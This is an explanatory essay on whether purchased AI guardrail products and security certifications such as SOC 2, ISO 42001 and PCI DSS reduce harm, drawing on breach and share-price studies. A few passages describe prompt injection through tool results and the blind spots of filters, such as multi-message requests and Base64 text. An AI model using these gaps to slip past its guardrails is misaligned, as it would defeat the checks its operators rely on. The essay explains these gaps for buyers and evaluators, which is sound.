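# Do Purchased AI Guardrails Make Systems Safer? Evidence from Security Certification

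## What guardrail products and compliance certificates are

A guardrail product is software that a firm buys to screen an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and to block, change or flag some of them. Most of these products screen a large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt. Banks, call centers and law firms use them with chatbots and increasingly with agents, which are models that can also act through other software, such as by looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund.

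Firms often cite their purchase of guardrails when a customer or regulator asks whether an AI system is safe. They have long offered similar evidence for computer security. Businesses that handle payment cards have to comply with PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, and software vendors give their customers audit reports and certificates. These practices are old enough that researchers have been able to check whether certified organizations had fewer incidents. AI guardrails are only a few years old, so the security research is a useful guide to how much a purchase or certificate can prove.

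### One request through a guarded chatbot

A retailer might have a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer might write that a parcel never came, ask for the money back, and paste in a card number.

The chatbot application sends that message to the guardrail first. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a guardrail for its model-rental service Bedrock, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the steps. The guardrail checks the message in parallel against every policy the retailer has switched on. If any policy triggers a block, the customer gets a refusal that the retailer wrote in advance instead of a response from the model. Here, the personal-data filter finds the card number and, depending on the settings, either blocks the whole message or replaces the number with a tag and lets the rest through.

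The model then reads the request and sends other software an instruction to look up the order. This instruction is a *tool call*, and it needs its own check. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points where the company's product can scan: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks work only for agents and are in preview, meaning Microsoft has not fully released them. Scanning the tool's response matters because the order record may contain text that a stranger wrote, including instructions aimed at the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the chipmaker's NeMo Guardrails library, adds two more places to check: the documents a system retrieves and the flow of the whole conversation. It describes input and output checks as the most common.

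Next the model calls the refund tool. If nothing checks that call, the refund goes through. The output check runs later, on the message telling the customer that the refund is on its way, and blocking that message does not reverse the refund. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe most existing guardrails, including Amazon's, as text filters that cannot control how an agent uses its tools. They were proposing a rival design, and vendors are adding checks on tool calls. The security company Palo Alto Networks extended its product to tool traffic in October 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*.

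The output check comes last. After it, the reply passes unchanged, has some words masked, or is replaced by the canned refusal. The guardrail may not do the blocking itself. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a guardrail that returns a verdict, which the calling application must then act on. If a retailer's programmers forget this step, the guardrail detects problems but doesn't stop them.

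Each checkpoint also adds a delay, which Microsoft puts at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. Microsoft advises busy services to start with only the essential controls, so a firm has a commercial reason to leave some checkpoints off.

### Kinds of filter, and who owns them

The word "guardrail" covers several different techniques, and most products combine a few of them. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a typical set. Content filters use classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as hate, violence or sexual content. Word filters are simple rules that match an exact list of words, such as profanities or competitors' names. Personal-data filters combine a statistical detector with fixed patterns, such as the format of an account number. Topic limits let the buyer describe a subject the chatbot should avoid, as in Amazon's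 example of a bank that blocks questions and answers about illegal investment advice. Grounding checks compare an answer with the source documents it should be based on. Prompt-injection detectors look for text meant to make the model ignore its instructions, such as a message ordering the chatbot to reveal its passwords.

All of these have blind spots that a buyer can find in the documentation. Google Cloud's Model Armor examines each prompt and each response separately, so it can miss a harmful request spread over several innocent-looking messages. It does not decode text in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. It also does not check audio or video, and it checks only the first 256 web links it finds.

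Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell guardrails alongside the models they host, and larger companies have bought many of the specialist startups. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* (2025) counted eight vendors that had spent more than $2 billion on AI security startups in 18 months. Check Point bought Lakera, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, F5 bought CalypsoAI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and CrowdStrike bought Pangea. In August 2026 the network security company Fortinet acquired Virtue AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). Harvey (2026), which makes AI for law firms, announced in September that it had bought Guardrails AI, the maker of an open-source framework with more than 250,000 downloads a month. In November CrowdStrike disclosed plans to buy Fiddler AI, whose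 models filter malicious prompts and harmful outputs, according to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

Forrester expected these filters to be included in firewalls and security suites that customers already pay for. A customer could therefore easily own a guardrail that nobody has configured.

### Who sets the policy and the threshold

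The vendor builds the detectors, and the buyer decides which of them run, at which checkpoints, how sensitive they are and what happens when one flags something. Sensitivity depends on the threshold, the level at which the guardrail treats an item as a violation. A strict threshold catches more harmful items but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the guardrail wrongly flags. A lenient threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that the guardrail lets through.

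The three cloud companies all offer settings named low, medium and high, but these names do not mean the same thing across companies. The Amazon column below follows AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

| Setting | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocks only what the classifier is highly confident is harmful | Flags anything with even a slight sign of a violation | Flags content of low severity and above |
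| Medium | Blocks at medium or high confidence | Flags at medium or high confidence | Flags content of medium severity and above |
| High | Blocks at low, medium or high confidence | Flags only near-certain violations | Flags only the most severe content |

"High" is thus Amazon's strictest setting and Google's most lenient. Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself, labeling "high" the most restrictive setting but describing it as the one that flags the least. Microsoft also advises customers to start with restrictive settings by choosing higher severity thresholds, but a firm that followed this advice literally would start with the weakest filter. Amazon and Google grade content by the classifier's confidence, while Microsoft grades it by severity. An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from "we run the filters on high" without knowing the vendor.

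The buyer also chooses what the guardrail does when it detects a violation, and one option is to let the content through. Google has an "inspect only" mode that logs violations without blocking them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes an equivalent mode called "detect". These modes are sensible for testing a filter before it affects customers, and Google recommends starting that way. Google also lists compliance auditing among the uses of its version, since the log can be used in a report. But the log exists only if the customer has separately turned on Google's logging service, so a firm can have a guardrail that neither blocks anything nor leaves a usable record.

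Guardrail settings interact in ways that are easy to miss. In Microsoft's product, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail has no violence control for tools, built on a model with violence detection on inputs and outputs. The product then doesn't scan the agent's tool calls for violence.

Vendors keep some decisions for themselves. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off harm detection on the models it sells directly, and Google's filter for child sexual abuse material is always on. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, so a filter may perform better or worse than when a customer last tested it. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

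### Standards, audits and certificates

A standard is a written set of requirements. In a self-assessment, an organization checks itself against the standard. In an audit, an examiner, usually from outside the organization, collects evidence by reading policies, sampling records and interviewing staff. An attestation is a signed statement, by either the organization or an auditor, that the organization meets the requirements. Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organization or product meets a standard. Outside bodies examine much more for some certifications than for others, and a reader can't tell how much from the word "certified."

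SOC 2 is the document that buyers of business software in the United States ask for most often. It is a report containing an accountant's opinion, although vendors like to call themselves "SOC 2 certified". According to the University of Virginia's *SOC 2*, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed it for reporting on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, and confidentiality or privacy. A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a rule that departing employees lose their passwords the same day. The accountants use one set of criteria to judge the company's description of its own system and another to judge whether the controls were well designed and worked. An appendix published by the US Department of Labor (2022) lists both sets. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type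 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period.

CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse forum software, has a Type 2 report for June 2025 to May 2026 that covers only security. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI for managing contracts, has one that covers security, availability and confidentiality. In both, the auditor assessed whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments. Neither report covers processing integrity, the category closest to whether a system's output is right, so a law department could not learn from ContractPodAI's report how often the AI misreads a clause.

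ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organization to decide which parts of the business are in scope, assess the risks there, choose controls, and keep reviewing the system. A certification body then audits whether this management system exists and is in use. Google Cloud mentions both SOC reports and ISO/IEC 27001 in its description of Model Armor, and specifies that they apply to the infrastructure. They cover the computers that run the filter, which could be well managed even if the filter missed half of all attacks.

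ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same idea to AI. It is a management system standard, so it covers who is responsible for AI in an organization, how the organization assesses risks and impacts, and how it monitors and improves. Of the three, it sounds the most like a safety certificate for AI. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that a firm can satisfy such a framework while its deployed agent still lacks meaningful controls at the moment it acts. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, the rule "Purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval" can become a check that runs before every order, but "Supplier ranking should be fair" has to be handled through design, audits and human review. Koch's argument is based on public summaries of the ISO standards and includes no survey of certified firms, so how common the gap is remains unknown.

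None of the three documents measures how well a guardrail detects harm. Measuring that requires running the product on prompts and responses that people have labeled harmful or harmless, then counting its mistakes. An auditor may well confirm that a vendor has a procedure for testing its filters, but the certificate does not set a minimum detection score or report the product's score.

### Four claims in one sentence

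When a firm announces that a certified guardrail protects its chatbot, a listener can hear at least four claims:

- the firm has installed a guardrail;
- the guardrail detects what it is meant to detect;
- the deployed system causes less harm than it would without one;
- the vendor holds a certificate.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. An invoice and a settings page support the first but not the second, as the inspect-only modes and the confusion over "high" show. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates availability from robustness when rating ways to govern AI systems in use. All three of the vendors it examines most closely have output filtering in production. Yet Ansari, who rates filtering together with limits on capabilities, judged it adequate in only two of twelve combinations of an adversary's role and skill. These are one researcher's ratings, with a second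 rater checking a sample of the mechanisms, and they are better evidence that availability and robustness differ than of how much they differ.

Good detection does not settle the third claim either, because the harm may come from something the filter was not built to detect. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* (Burt, Maietta and Posniewski) gives the example of plausible but wrong medical or financial guidance, which contains no forbidden word and looks normal to a filter. The retailer's chatbot could block every insult and every injected instruction and still misquote the refund policy. The model might also have refused most of the blocked requests anyway, in which case the filter would log many blocks but have little effect. Testing the third claim requires measuring harm with and without the guardrail.

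A compliance certificate is usually issued to a company and covers how that company operates. Ansari lists the certificates that the AI developer Anthropic publishes, including SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and counts them as evidence about customer identity and request tracing. Ansari lists output filtering separately, with its own evidence.

*Compliance theater* means meeting the visible requirements of a rule without reducing the risk it targets. An example would be a firm that permanently leaves its guardrail in inspect-only mode, because the questionnaire asks only whether it has one, and never acts on the log. Sociologists use a related term, *symbolic adoption*, for taking up a practice to look legitimate while daily work stays the same; the opposite is substantive adoption. Burt and his co-authors come close to alleging compliance theater when they write that a firm relying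 on guardrails alone "may just be managing appearances." All three work for Luminos.AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, so they have something to gain from that conclusion. The charge is hard to prove from paperwork, since a firm that changed its habits and a firm that changed only its documents can hold identical certificates. Evidence of what happened after certification could distinguish them.

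### Predicting fewer incidents and causing fewer

Two questions about incidents follow, and they can have different answers. Does certification predict fewer incidents? And does it cause them to fall?

Whether a certificate predicts fewer breaches is a separate question from whether it prevents them, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1,000 certified firms have a total of 20 breaches a year and 1,000 uncertified firms have 40. The certificate predicts fewer breaches. But if the certified firms were already having 20 a year before they applied, because careful firms are the ones that apply, and nothing else changed, then the certificate had no effect. The whole gap is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who seeks or obtains the certificate. Now suppose instead that the firms that apply are the ones holding the most valuable data, and that certification cuts their breaches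 from 60 a year to 45, with nothing else changing. The certificate's causal effect is to prevent a quarter of their breaches, even though they still have more than the uncertified firms' 40.

An insurer setting a price, or a company choosing between two suppliers, can use a certificate that predicts better security even if it doesn't cause it. A firm deciding whether to pay for certification or a guardrail needs to know what the purchase would change. So does a regulator considering making either one compulsory. Once every firm has to hold the certificate, holding it no longer identifies the careful ones, so any benefit has to come from the causal effect.

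## What theory predicts about certificates and incidents

Even a certificate that has no effect on security can be correlated with fewer or more breaches, depending on which firms apply and which of them pass.

### One certificate, two opposite results

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, half have strong security and half have weak security. Each year, 2% of the strong firms and 10% of the weak firms suffer a breach. An auditor passes 90% of the strong firms that apply for a certificate and 60% of the weak ones. Getting the certificate doesn't change a firm's breach rate.

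If every firm applies, 450 strong and 300 weak firms get certified. Certified firms look much safer than the 250 that fail: they have 39 breaches a year, a rate of 5.2%, while the firms that fail have 21, a rate of 8.4%.

If only 20% of the strong firms and 60% of the weak ones apply to the same auditor, 90 strong and 180 weak firms get certified. Their breach rate is 7.3%, compared with 5.5% for the other 730 firms. Certified firms are now the riskier group, although the auditor is as strict as before and the 1,000 firms still have 60 breaches in total.

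*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *t* mean that a firm is trustworthy and *s* that it holds the seal. The seal should raise a customer's confidence only if P(*t*|*s*) > P(*t*), which simplifies to P(*s*|*t*) > P(*s*|not *t*). Trustworthy firms must therefore be more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold the seal. The first case above meets this condition, since 90% of strong firms and 60% of weak ones hold the seal. In the second, the figures are 18% and 36%, so the condition fails.

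Selection can also hide a real benefit. In the second case, if certification prevented a quarter of the certified firms' breaches, both groups would have a breach rate of 5.5%.

### Who applies and who passes

Signaling theory, which the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973, gives an optimistic account of who applies for certification. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, apply it to ISO/IEC 27001. Customers can't see how secure a supplier is, so they look for a visible sign that a secure supplier can get more cheaply than a less secure one. A secure supplier already meets most of the standard's requirements, while a less secure one has to train staff and reorganize. Certification typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000.

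Suppose the certificate costs a strong firm €50,000 and a weak one €200,000. If it brings in €100,000 of extra profit, only strong firms apply, and holding it is good evidence of strength even if preparing for it taught them nothing. If big customers start requiring it and its value rises to €300,000, weak firms apply too, and its value as evidence then depends on how well the auditor screens them out. A certificate can therefore become less informative as more buyers demand it. Özmen and colleagues cite a German survey by Mirtsch in which certified organizations had fewer breaches than others that followed the standard without certification. Signaling would produce that result even if certification did not improve security.

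Adverse selection is the opposite case, in which worse firms are more eager to apply. Strong firms may not bother because, as Özmen and colleagues point out, a company with an established brand or a dominant market position may not need a certificate to look competent. A dubious firm has more to gain from the credibility a certificate provides. Edelman developed the theory for website privacy seals such as TRUSTe's, and argues that firms can keep paying for a worthless seal because some customers learn slowly and others may never learn. When customers learn slowly, the good firms that got the seal early lend their reputation to the bad ones that come later. If slow learning is the explanation, the average quality of seal holders should fall over time.

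The auditor's incentives also matter. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, notes that certifiers may earn money only for the certificates they issue. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, describe a similar conflict in payment hardware testing. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor chooses and pays the testing laboratory. Government bodies license the laboratories and issue the certificates, which should keep standards up. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its license, and strict laboratories complained of losing business.

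Their worst example is a card terminal whose maker advertised that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A thief could record customers' PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. A licensed laboratory, which the researchers could not identify, had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had certified it. These are cases and complaints, so they don't show how often auditors are lenient with clients.

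In the worked example, a lenient auditor is one who passes more weak firms. If every firm applies and the auditor passes 90% of both types, certified and uncertified firms both have a breach rate of 6%. Leniency alone can eliminate the difference in breach rates, but for certified firms to have the higher rate, weak firms must also be more likely to apply.

### How firms behave once there is a checklist

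So far the firms' security has stayed fixed, but a standard can also change what they do. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2016), in *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security*, modeled a firm with two security controls, only one of which the standard covers, and showed that a stricter standard does not necessarily make the firm more secure. This could happen because a firm that has to spend more on the covered control may spend less on the other. Lee and colleagues also found that if compliance reduces what a firm owes after a breach, the link between the standard and the firm's security gets weaker.

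Murdoch and colleagues give an example of a certified part in an insecure system. IBM's 4758, a device that banks used to guard their encryption keys, had achieved the highest level of a US government standard. It had tamper-detecting mesh and X-ray detectors to stop anyone from getting inside. But the evaluators had not covered the software that was supposed to prevent any single employee from extracting the keys. Without opening the device, an attacker could have it generate two short keys, find them by trial and error (about two days in 2001), join them into one long key and use that to extract the others.

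Firms may also become less careful after the audit. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate typically lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time and a recertification audit at the end. A firm might remove old accounts and install overdue updates before the auditor arrives, then neglect both tasks afterward. Its managers might also take more risks, such as connecting more systems to the internet, because they believe the certificate means the firm is protected.

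Attackers may react to a certificate too. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares security signals to an alarm company's sticker on a window, which deters burglars whether or not the house has an alarm. A certificate could likewise prevent breaches for a while without improving any defenses. It could also invite attacks by drawing attention to the firm.

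### Symbolic adoption

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give the classic account of how an organization can satisfy a rule without changing its work. They argue that organizations adopt departments, programs and procedures partly because society expects them to, and that this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. But the expected procedures often conflict with getting the job done, and an organization that monitored the conflict closely would only record its own failures. It therefore keeps the formal structure in place while staff work out informally how to do the job, a separation Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*.

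Meyer and Rowan also explain why audits might fail to catch this. Decoupled organizations minimize inspection or make it ceremonial, and they define their goals as activities, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients." Accreditors and government agencies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable and certain than relying on inspection. Customers who demand a SOC 2 report but never read it fit this theory.

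Decoupling can happen without dishonesty. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without being planned. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) broadened the concept to include organizations that carry out a procedure but get little from it because it has little to do with the goal. This is harder for an auditor to detect, because staff follow every rule and an audit that checks whether they do so finds nothing wrong.

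Angst and colleagues treat symbolic and substantive adoption as the two ends of a scale. They expected symbolic adoption to be more common in organizations that have little money to spare and attract little attention from regulators and the press, and they tested this idea on hospitals. They also acknowledge that no direct measure of symbolic adoption exists. Without one, a researcher could make the theory fit any result by calling adoption "symbolic" whenever breaches continue and "substantive" whenever they stop. A fair test needs separate evidence of how seriously a firm took the standard, such as its training or its budget.

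### What share prices say about motive

If certificates win business, firms have a reason to get them that has nothing to do with security. Researchers have looked for evidence of this benefit in share prices using *event studies*, which compare the change in a company's share price around an event with the change predicted from the wider market's movement. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, give the example of Capita, a British outsourcing company. Its shares rose 0.787% on the day in 2017 when one of its subsidiaries renewed a security certificate. The predicted rise was 0.039%, so the *abnormal return* was 0.748%.

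Results for ISO/IEC 27001 conflict. Malliouris and Simpson report that Deane and colleagues studied 111 US announcements between 2005 and 2015 and found an average abnormal gain of 0.72% over two days. Malliouris and Simpson's own study of 76 certifications in 24 countries and territories found an average loss of about 1.2% over six trading days. Özmen and colleagues list two studies that found no significant effect, one by Tejay and Shoraka of 32 US companies and one by Hsu and colleagues of 25 firms in Europe and the United States. Studies that small could easily fail to detect a gain of 0.7%.

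There are two reasons to doubt this loss. Of the 76 certificates, 58 went to subsidiaries, and one subsidiary's certificate is unlikely to reduce its parent company's value by more than 1%. The researchers also took their dates from a certification directory that investors may not have been watching. To explain the loss, the researchers suggest that investors saw a large cost with too little benefit, or that markets outside the United States react differently.

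Malliouris and Simpson also examined 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a basic British certificate, and found an average gain of about 1.1%. A few large gains account for much of that average, which falls to 0.3% when the researchers limit the influence of extreme values. They attribute the gain to firms needing Cyber Essentials to bid for certain government contracts. Staffing and defense companies, which often depend on such contracts, make up a large part of the sample. The researchers also cite earlier work in which share prices rose after security investments that a firm could exploit commercially and fell after investments meant only to improve security.

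A share-price gain is evidence that investors expect the certificate to make the company money. It's poor evidence about security, because winning a contract with the certificate raises a firm's share price whether its security is weak or strong. The price also moves within days, long before anyone can count breaches. A fall in share price doesn't show that the controls are useless, as Malliouris and Simpson say of their own result.

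### Why reluctant compliance might still help

A firm that only wants the certificate may have to do useful work to get it. Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. A company that had neglected its updates would be safer after installing them, whatever its reason.

*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, although its main concern is firms that do the minimum. It models a planned Japanese scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars. In the model, every firm that joins spends exactly the minimum for its rating. But the minimum for three stars is 60,000 units, and with the model's parameters a firm would spend only about 39,000 without the scheme. Joining therefore makes the firm considerably safer, reducing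 its expected losses from breaches from about 13,000 units to about 2,300.

That conclusion assumes that the government sets the minimum above what firms would have spent anyway, and that money spent to satisfy the checklist reduces risk as much as any other security spending. The theory of decoupling disputes the second assumption. When Kanai and Matsuura lowered the model's three-star minimum to 50,000, firms joined sooner but never moved up to four stars, because the extra business was no longer worth the larger increase in cost.

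Meyer and Rowan also allowed that people who publicly commit to a procedure may work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly. They thought such a commitment might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. TRUSTe (2006) defended its seal by saying that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first, but rewording a privacy policy would count as a change.

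### What to look for in the data

Each mechanism predicts something different about incidents, especially when researchers can follow the same firms over time.

| Mechanism | Certified compared with uncertified firms | The same firm before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Signaling | Fewer incidents | No change |
| Adverse selection | More incidents | No change |
| Auditors who depend on their clients | Little difference, except where auditors are strict | Little change |
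| Effort shifted to what the standard covers | Fewer incidents of the kinds covered, possibly more of other kinds | The same pattern |
| Relaxed vigilance | A certified firm's advantage shrinks as its last audit recedes | A fall around the audit, then a rise |
| Symbolic adoption | Large differences among certified firms | Improvement only where daily work changed |
| Neglected basics put right | Fewer incidents, unless the applicants started out much worse | The biggest falls in the weakest firms |

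Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too. Malliouris and Simpson cite research showing that firms are more likely to invest in security in the year after a breach. Breaches are fairly rare, so a firm that gets certified after a bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without the certificate. ISO/IEC 27001 also includes controls for managing incidents, so a newly certified firm may start finding breaches it used to miss, which would raise its recorded count. A convincing study therefore needs to compare certified firms with similar uncertified firms over the same years, preferably using a count of incidents that doesn't rely on the firms to detect and report them.

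## Breach investigations and surveys of payment-card compliance

Firms that handle payment cards have long cited compliance as proof of security. The first version of PCI DSS came out in December 2004, and within a few years firms that had passed its audits were announcing large breaches. Much of the public argument about whether compliance helps relies on reports by Verizon, which audits merchants and also investigates their breaches, and on a survey sponsored by a security vendor. None of these followed similar compliant and noncompliant firms over the same years, so their figures need further analysis before they can be used to assess risk.

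### How a merchant proves compliance

PCI DSS applies to every organization that stores, processes or transmits card data. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* lists the standard's twelve requirements, which cover most of ordinary computer security. A firm must run firewalls and other network controls, replace insecure default settings, protect stored account data, encrypt card data sent over public networks, defend against malicious software, and keep its own software secure and up to date. It must also limit access to people who need it, identify each user, restrict physical access, log and monitor activity, test its security regularly, and maintain written security policies. Each requirement contains many smaller ones, and a firm is compliant only if it meets every one that applies to it.

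How a merchant proves compliance depends on its size. Visa and Mastercard sort merchants into four levels by their yearly number of card transactions. Level 1 is for merchants with more than six million, Level 2 for those with one to six million, Level 3 for online merchants with 20,000 to one million, and Level 4 for everyone smaller. Level 1 merchants need a yearly on-site assessment, usually by a *qualified security assessor*, an outside auditor approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead, so "PCI compliant" can mean either that an auditor assessed the merchant or that the merchant assessed itself. Many merchants with systems exposed to the internet also need a quarterly scan by an *approved scanning vendor*, which checks for known weaknesses from outside. Researchers have separately tested how much these scans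 miss.

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but doesn't fine anyone. The card companies that founded the Council enforce it. The Council's *Payment Card Industry Security Standards* names them as American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa. They fine the merchant's bank, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant under their contract. A few US states have written the standard into law, but elsewhere it is a matter of contract. Verizon (2015) warns that a merchant that refuses to comply may get worse terms or lose service, and that one that suffers a breach and turns out to have been noncompliant is likely to face significant penalty fees. An investigator's verdict on compliance after a breach can therefore cost a merchant a lot of money.

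Version 4.0.1 has been the only active version since the end of 2024. It is a light revision of version 4.0, which replaced 3.2.1 in March 2024 and expanded the document from 139 pages to 360. The last of version 4.0's new requirements became compulsory on March 31, 2025. One addition requires online merchants to keep an inventory of the scripts running on their payment pages, because thieves had started using such scripts to copy card numbers as customers typed them. The breach studies below all concern earlier versions.

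### Assessed firms and breached firms

Verizon sells PCI assessments, and the card industry has also approved it to do forensic investigations after a breach. It wrote its compliance reports from its own clients' files. It had an obvious interest in finding that compliance is worth paying for, but it also had data that few others could get.

For its 2010 report, Verizon reviewed about 200 assessments from 2008 and 2009. Network Computing's *Verizon PCI Report* (2010) describes the sample as a cross-section of clients from all four merchant levels. When assessors first evaluated the firms, 22% were fully compliant, although the average firm met 81% of the required procedures. At the end of each breach investigation, Verizon's staff also judge how well the victim met the standard. Verizon compared these judgments with the assessments and found that breached organizations were 50% less likely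 to be compliant than its ordinary PCI clients.

*Verizon PCI Report is Out* (Chuvakin, 2010) quotes the report as suggesting from this comparison that a firm hoping to avoid breaches is "better off pursuing PCI DSS than shunning it altogether." Verizon's press release made the stronger claim that following the standards "can dramatically reduce such incidents." The comparison can't support that claim because it doesn't show how any firm's breach rate changed when the firm became compliant.

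Verizon repeated the comparison in its 2015 report, calling its assessment clients the control group. In the 2014 data, 80% of those clients failed their interim assessment, the check before an auditor signs off. Breached firms did worse, by an average of 36 percentage points per requirement.

| Requirement | Report | Assessed firms that met it | Breached firms that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect stored data | 2010 | 43% | 19% |
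| Log and monitor access | 2010 | 39% | 15% |
| Test security regularly | 2010 | 38% | 19% |
| Maintain firewalls | 2015 | 71% | 27% |
| Maintain antivirus software | 2015 | 80% | 36% |
| Protect stored data | 2015 | 62% | 36% |
| Test security regularly | 2015 | 33% | 9% |

The 2015 report also found that no breached firm met the requirements on logging or on keeping software secure and up to date. It found no discernible difference between the groups in encrypting data in transit, restricting physical access or changing default settings. This pattern is some evidence in the standard's favor, because firms that were just generally sloppier should have done worse on everything. The evidence isn't strong, though, because Verizon explains two of the three ties by noting that few large organizations send card data unencrypted or leave hard drives lying around, which left little room for a difference.

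The two groups also got different examinations. An assessor tests every control to confirm compliance, while a forensic investigator looks for failures and makes a high-level judgment on each of the twelve requirements. Verizon expected this difference to make the breached firms look more compliant, presumably because a quicker check misses small gaps. But hindsight has the opposite effect, because an investigator who knows how the thieves got in also knows which requirement to look at first.

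### From compliance rates to breach rates

"Breached firms are 50% less likely to be compliant" doesn't mean that compliant firms are 50% less likely to suffer a breach. Suppose *c* is the share of all firms that are compliant and *b* is the share of breached firms that are. If both groups come from the same population, Bayes' rule gives

(breach rate of compliant firms) / (breach rate of noncompliant firms) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)].

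Verizon's 2010 figures suggest that 22% of all firms (*c*) and half that share, 11%, of breached firms (*b*) were compliant. Out of 1,000 firms, 220 would be compliant and 780 would not. If 100 of the 1,000 suffered a breach, 11 of the victims would be compliant and 89 would not. The breach rate would be 5.0% for compliant firms and 11.4% for the others, so compliant firms would be 56% less likely to suffer a breach. Any other number of breaches would give the same ratio between the two rates.

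The assumption that both groups come from the same population matters a great deal. In a press release for the 2015 report, Verizon described the assessed firms as "Fortune 500 and large multinational firms" in more than 30 countries. But a firm of any size can need a breach investigation, and eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) mentions that Verizon's investigators had seen criminals turning to smaller organizations.

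Suppose 22% of 1,000 large firms and 10% of 10,000 small firms are compliant, and every firm has a 5% chance of a breach whether or not it complies. Fifty large firms would suffer a breach, including 11 compliant ones, and so would 500 small firms, including 50 compliant ones. Compliant firms would then make up 61 of the 550 victims, or 11%. An auditor whose clients are all large would report that 22% of ordinary firms comply but only 11% of breached firms do. This matches the 2010 result, even though compliance prevents no breaches in this example.

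A mismatch can also make compliance look less useful than it is. This would happen if thieves prefer big retailers with millions of card numbers and those retailers comply more often than the auditor's typical client. The 2010 sample included small merchants, so the problem may be milder there. But small merchants that hire Verizon when they could fill in a questionnaire are unusual, and according to the passages Chuvakin quotes, these clients had at least some expectation of passing.

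Even with perfectly matched populations, the 56% could be a selection effect, since firms that keep up with 300 requirements probably have bigger security budgets and better staff.

### The Ponemon survey of 2011

In a survey, researchers can ask the same questions of firms with and without breaches, which avoids comparing an auditor's clients with an investigator's. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 670 IT security practitioners at US and multinational organizations. Among those at compliant organizations, 64% reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38% at noncompliant ones. Imperva, a security vendor, sponsored the survey, according to Dark Reading. The vendor's products included web application firewalls, which merchants can use to meet part of the standard.

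In other words, 36% of compliant firms and 62% of noncompliant firms had at least one card breach in two years, a ratio of 0.58. The 62% figure is so high that some respondents may have counted minor incidents. Respondents were also describing their own employers, and someone who wanted their employer to look good could overstate its compliance and leave out a breach in the same questionnaire.

Other errors would make the standard look worse than it is. A firm that became compliant because of a breach could count as both compliant and breached. A noncompliant firm with poor monitoring might never have noticed its breaches. Readers cannot tell from the published percentages which errors were larger.

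The same survey found that 88% of respondents did not agree that PCI DSS had a positive effect on the number of breaches. According to eWeek, 39% considered better data security a benefit of compliance, and 33% thought the benefits were worth the cost. Imperva's chief technology officer nevertheless said that companies that try to comply "are likely to suffer fewer breaches than those who don't, period."

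He and the 88% could both be right, because a selection effect could leave compliant firms with fewer breaches even if the standard itself prevented none. But practitioners may also be bad judges of what the standard prevents, since nobody notices a breach that an update prevented. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is correct.

### Has a compliant firm ever suffered a breach?

Verizon's 2015 report makes the bolder claim that none of the companies its forensic team had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when it was breached. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) makes the same claim about nearly 300 payment-card breaches between 2010 and 2016.

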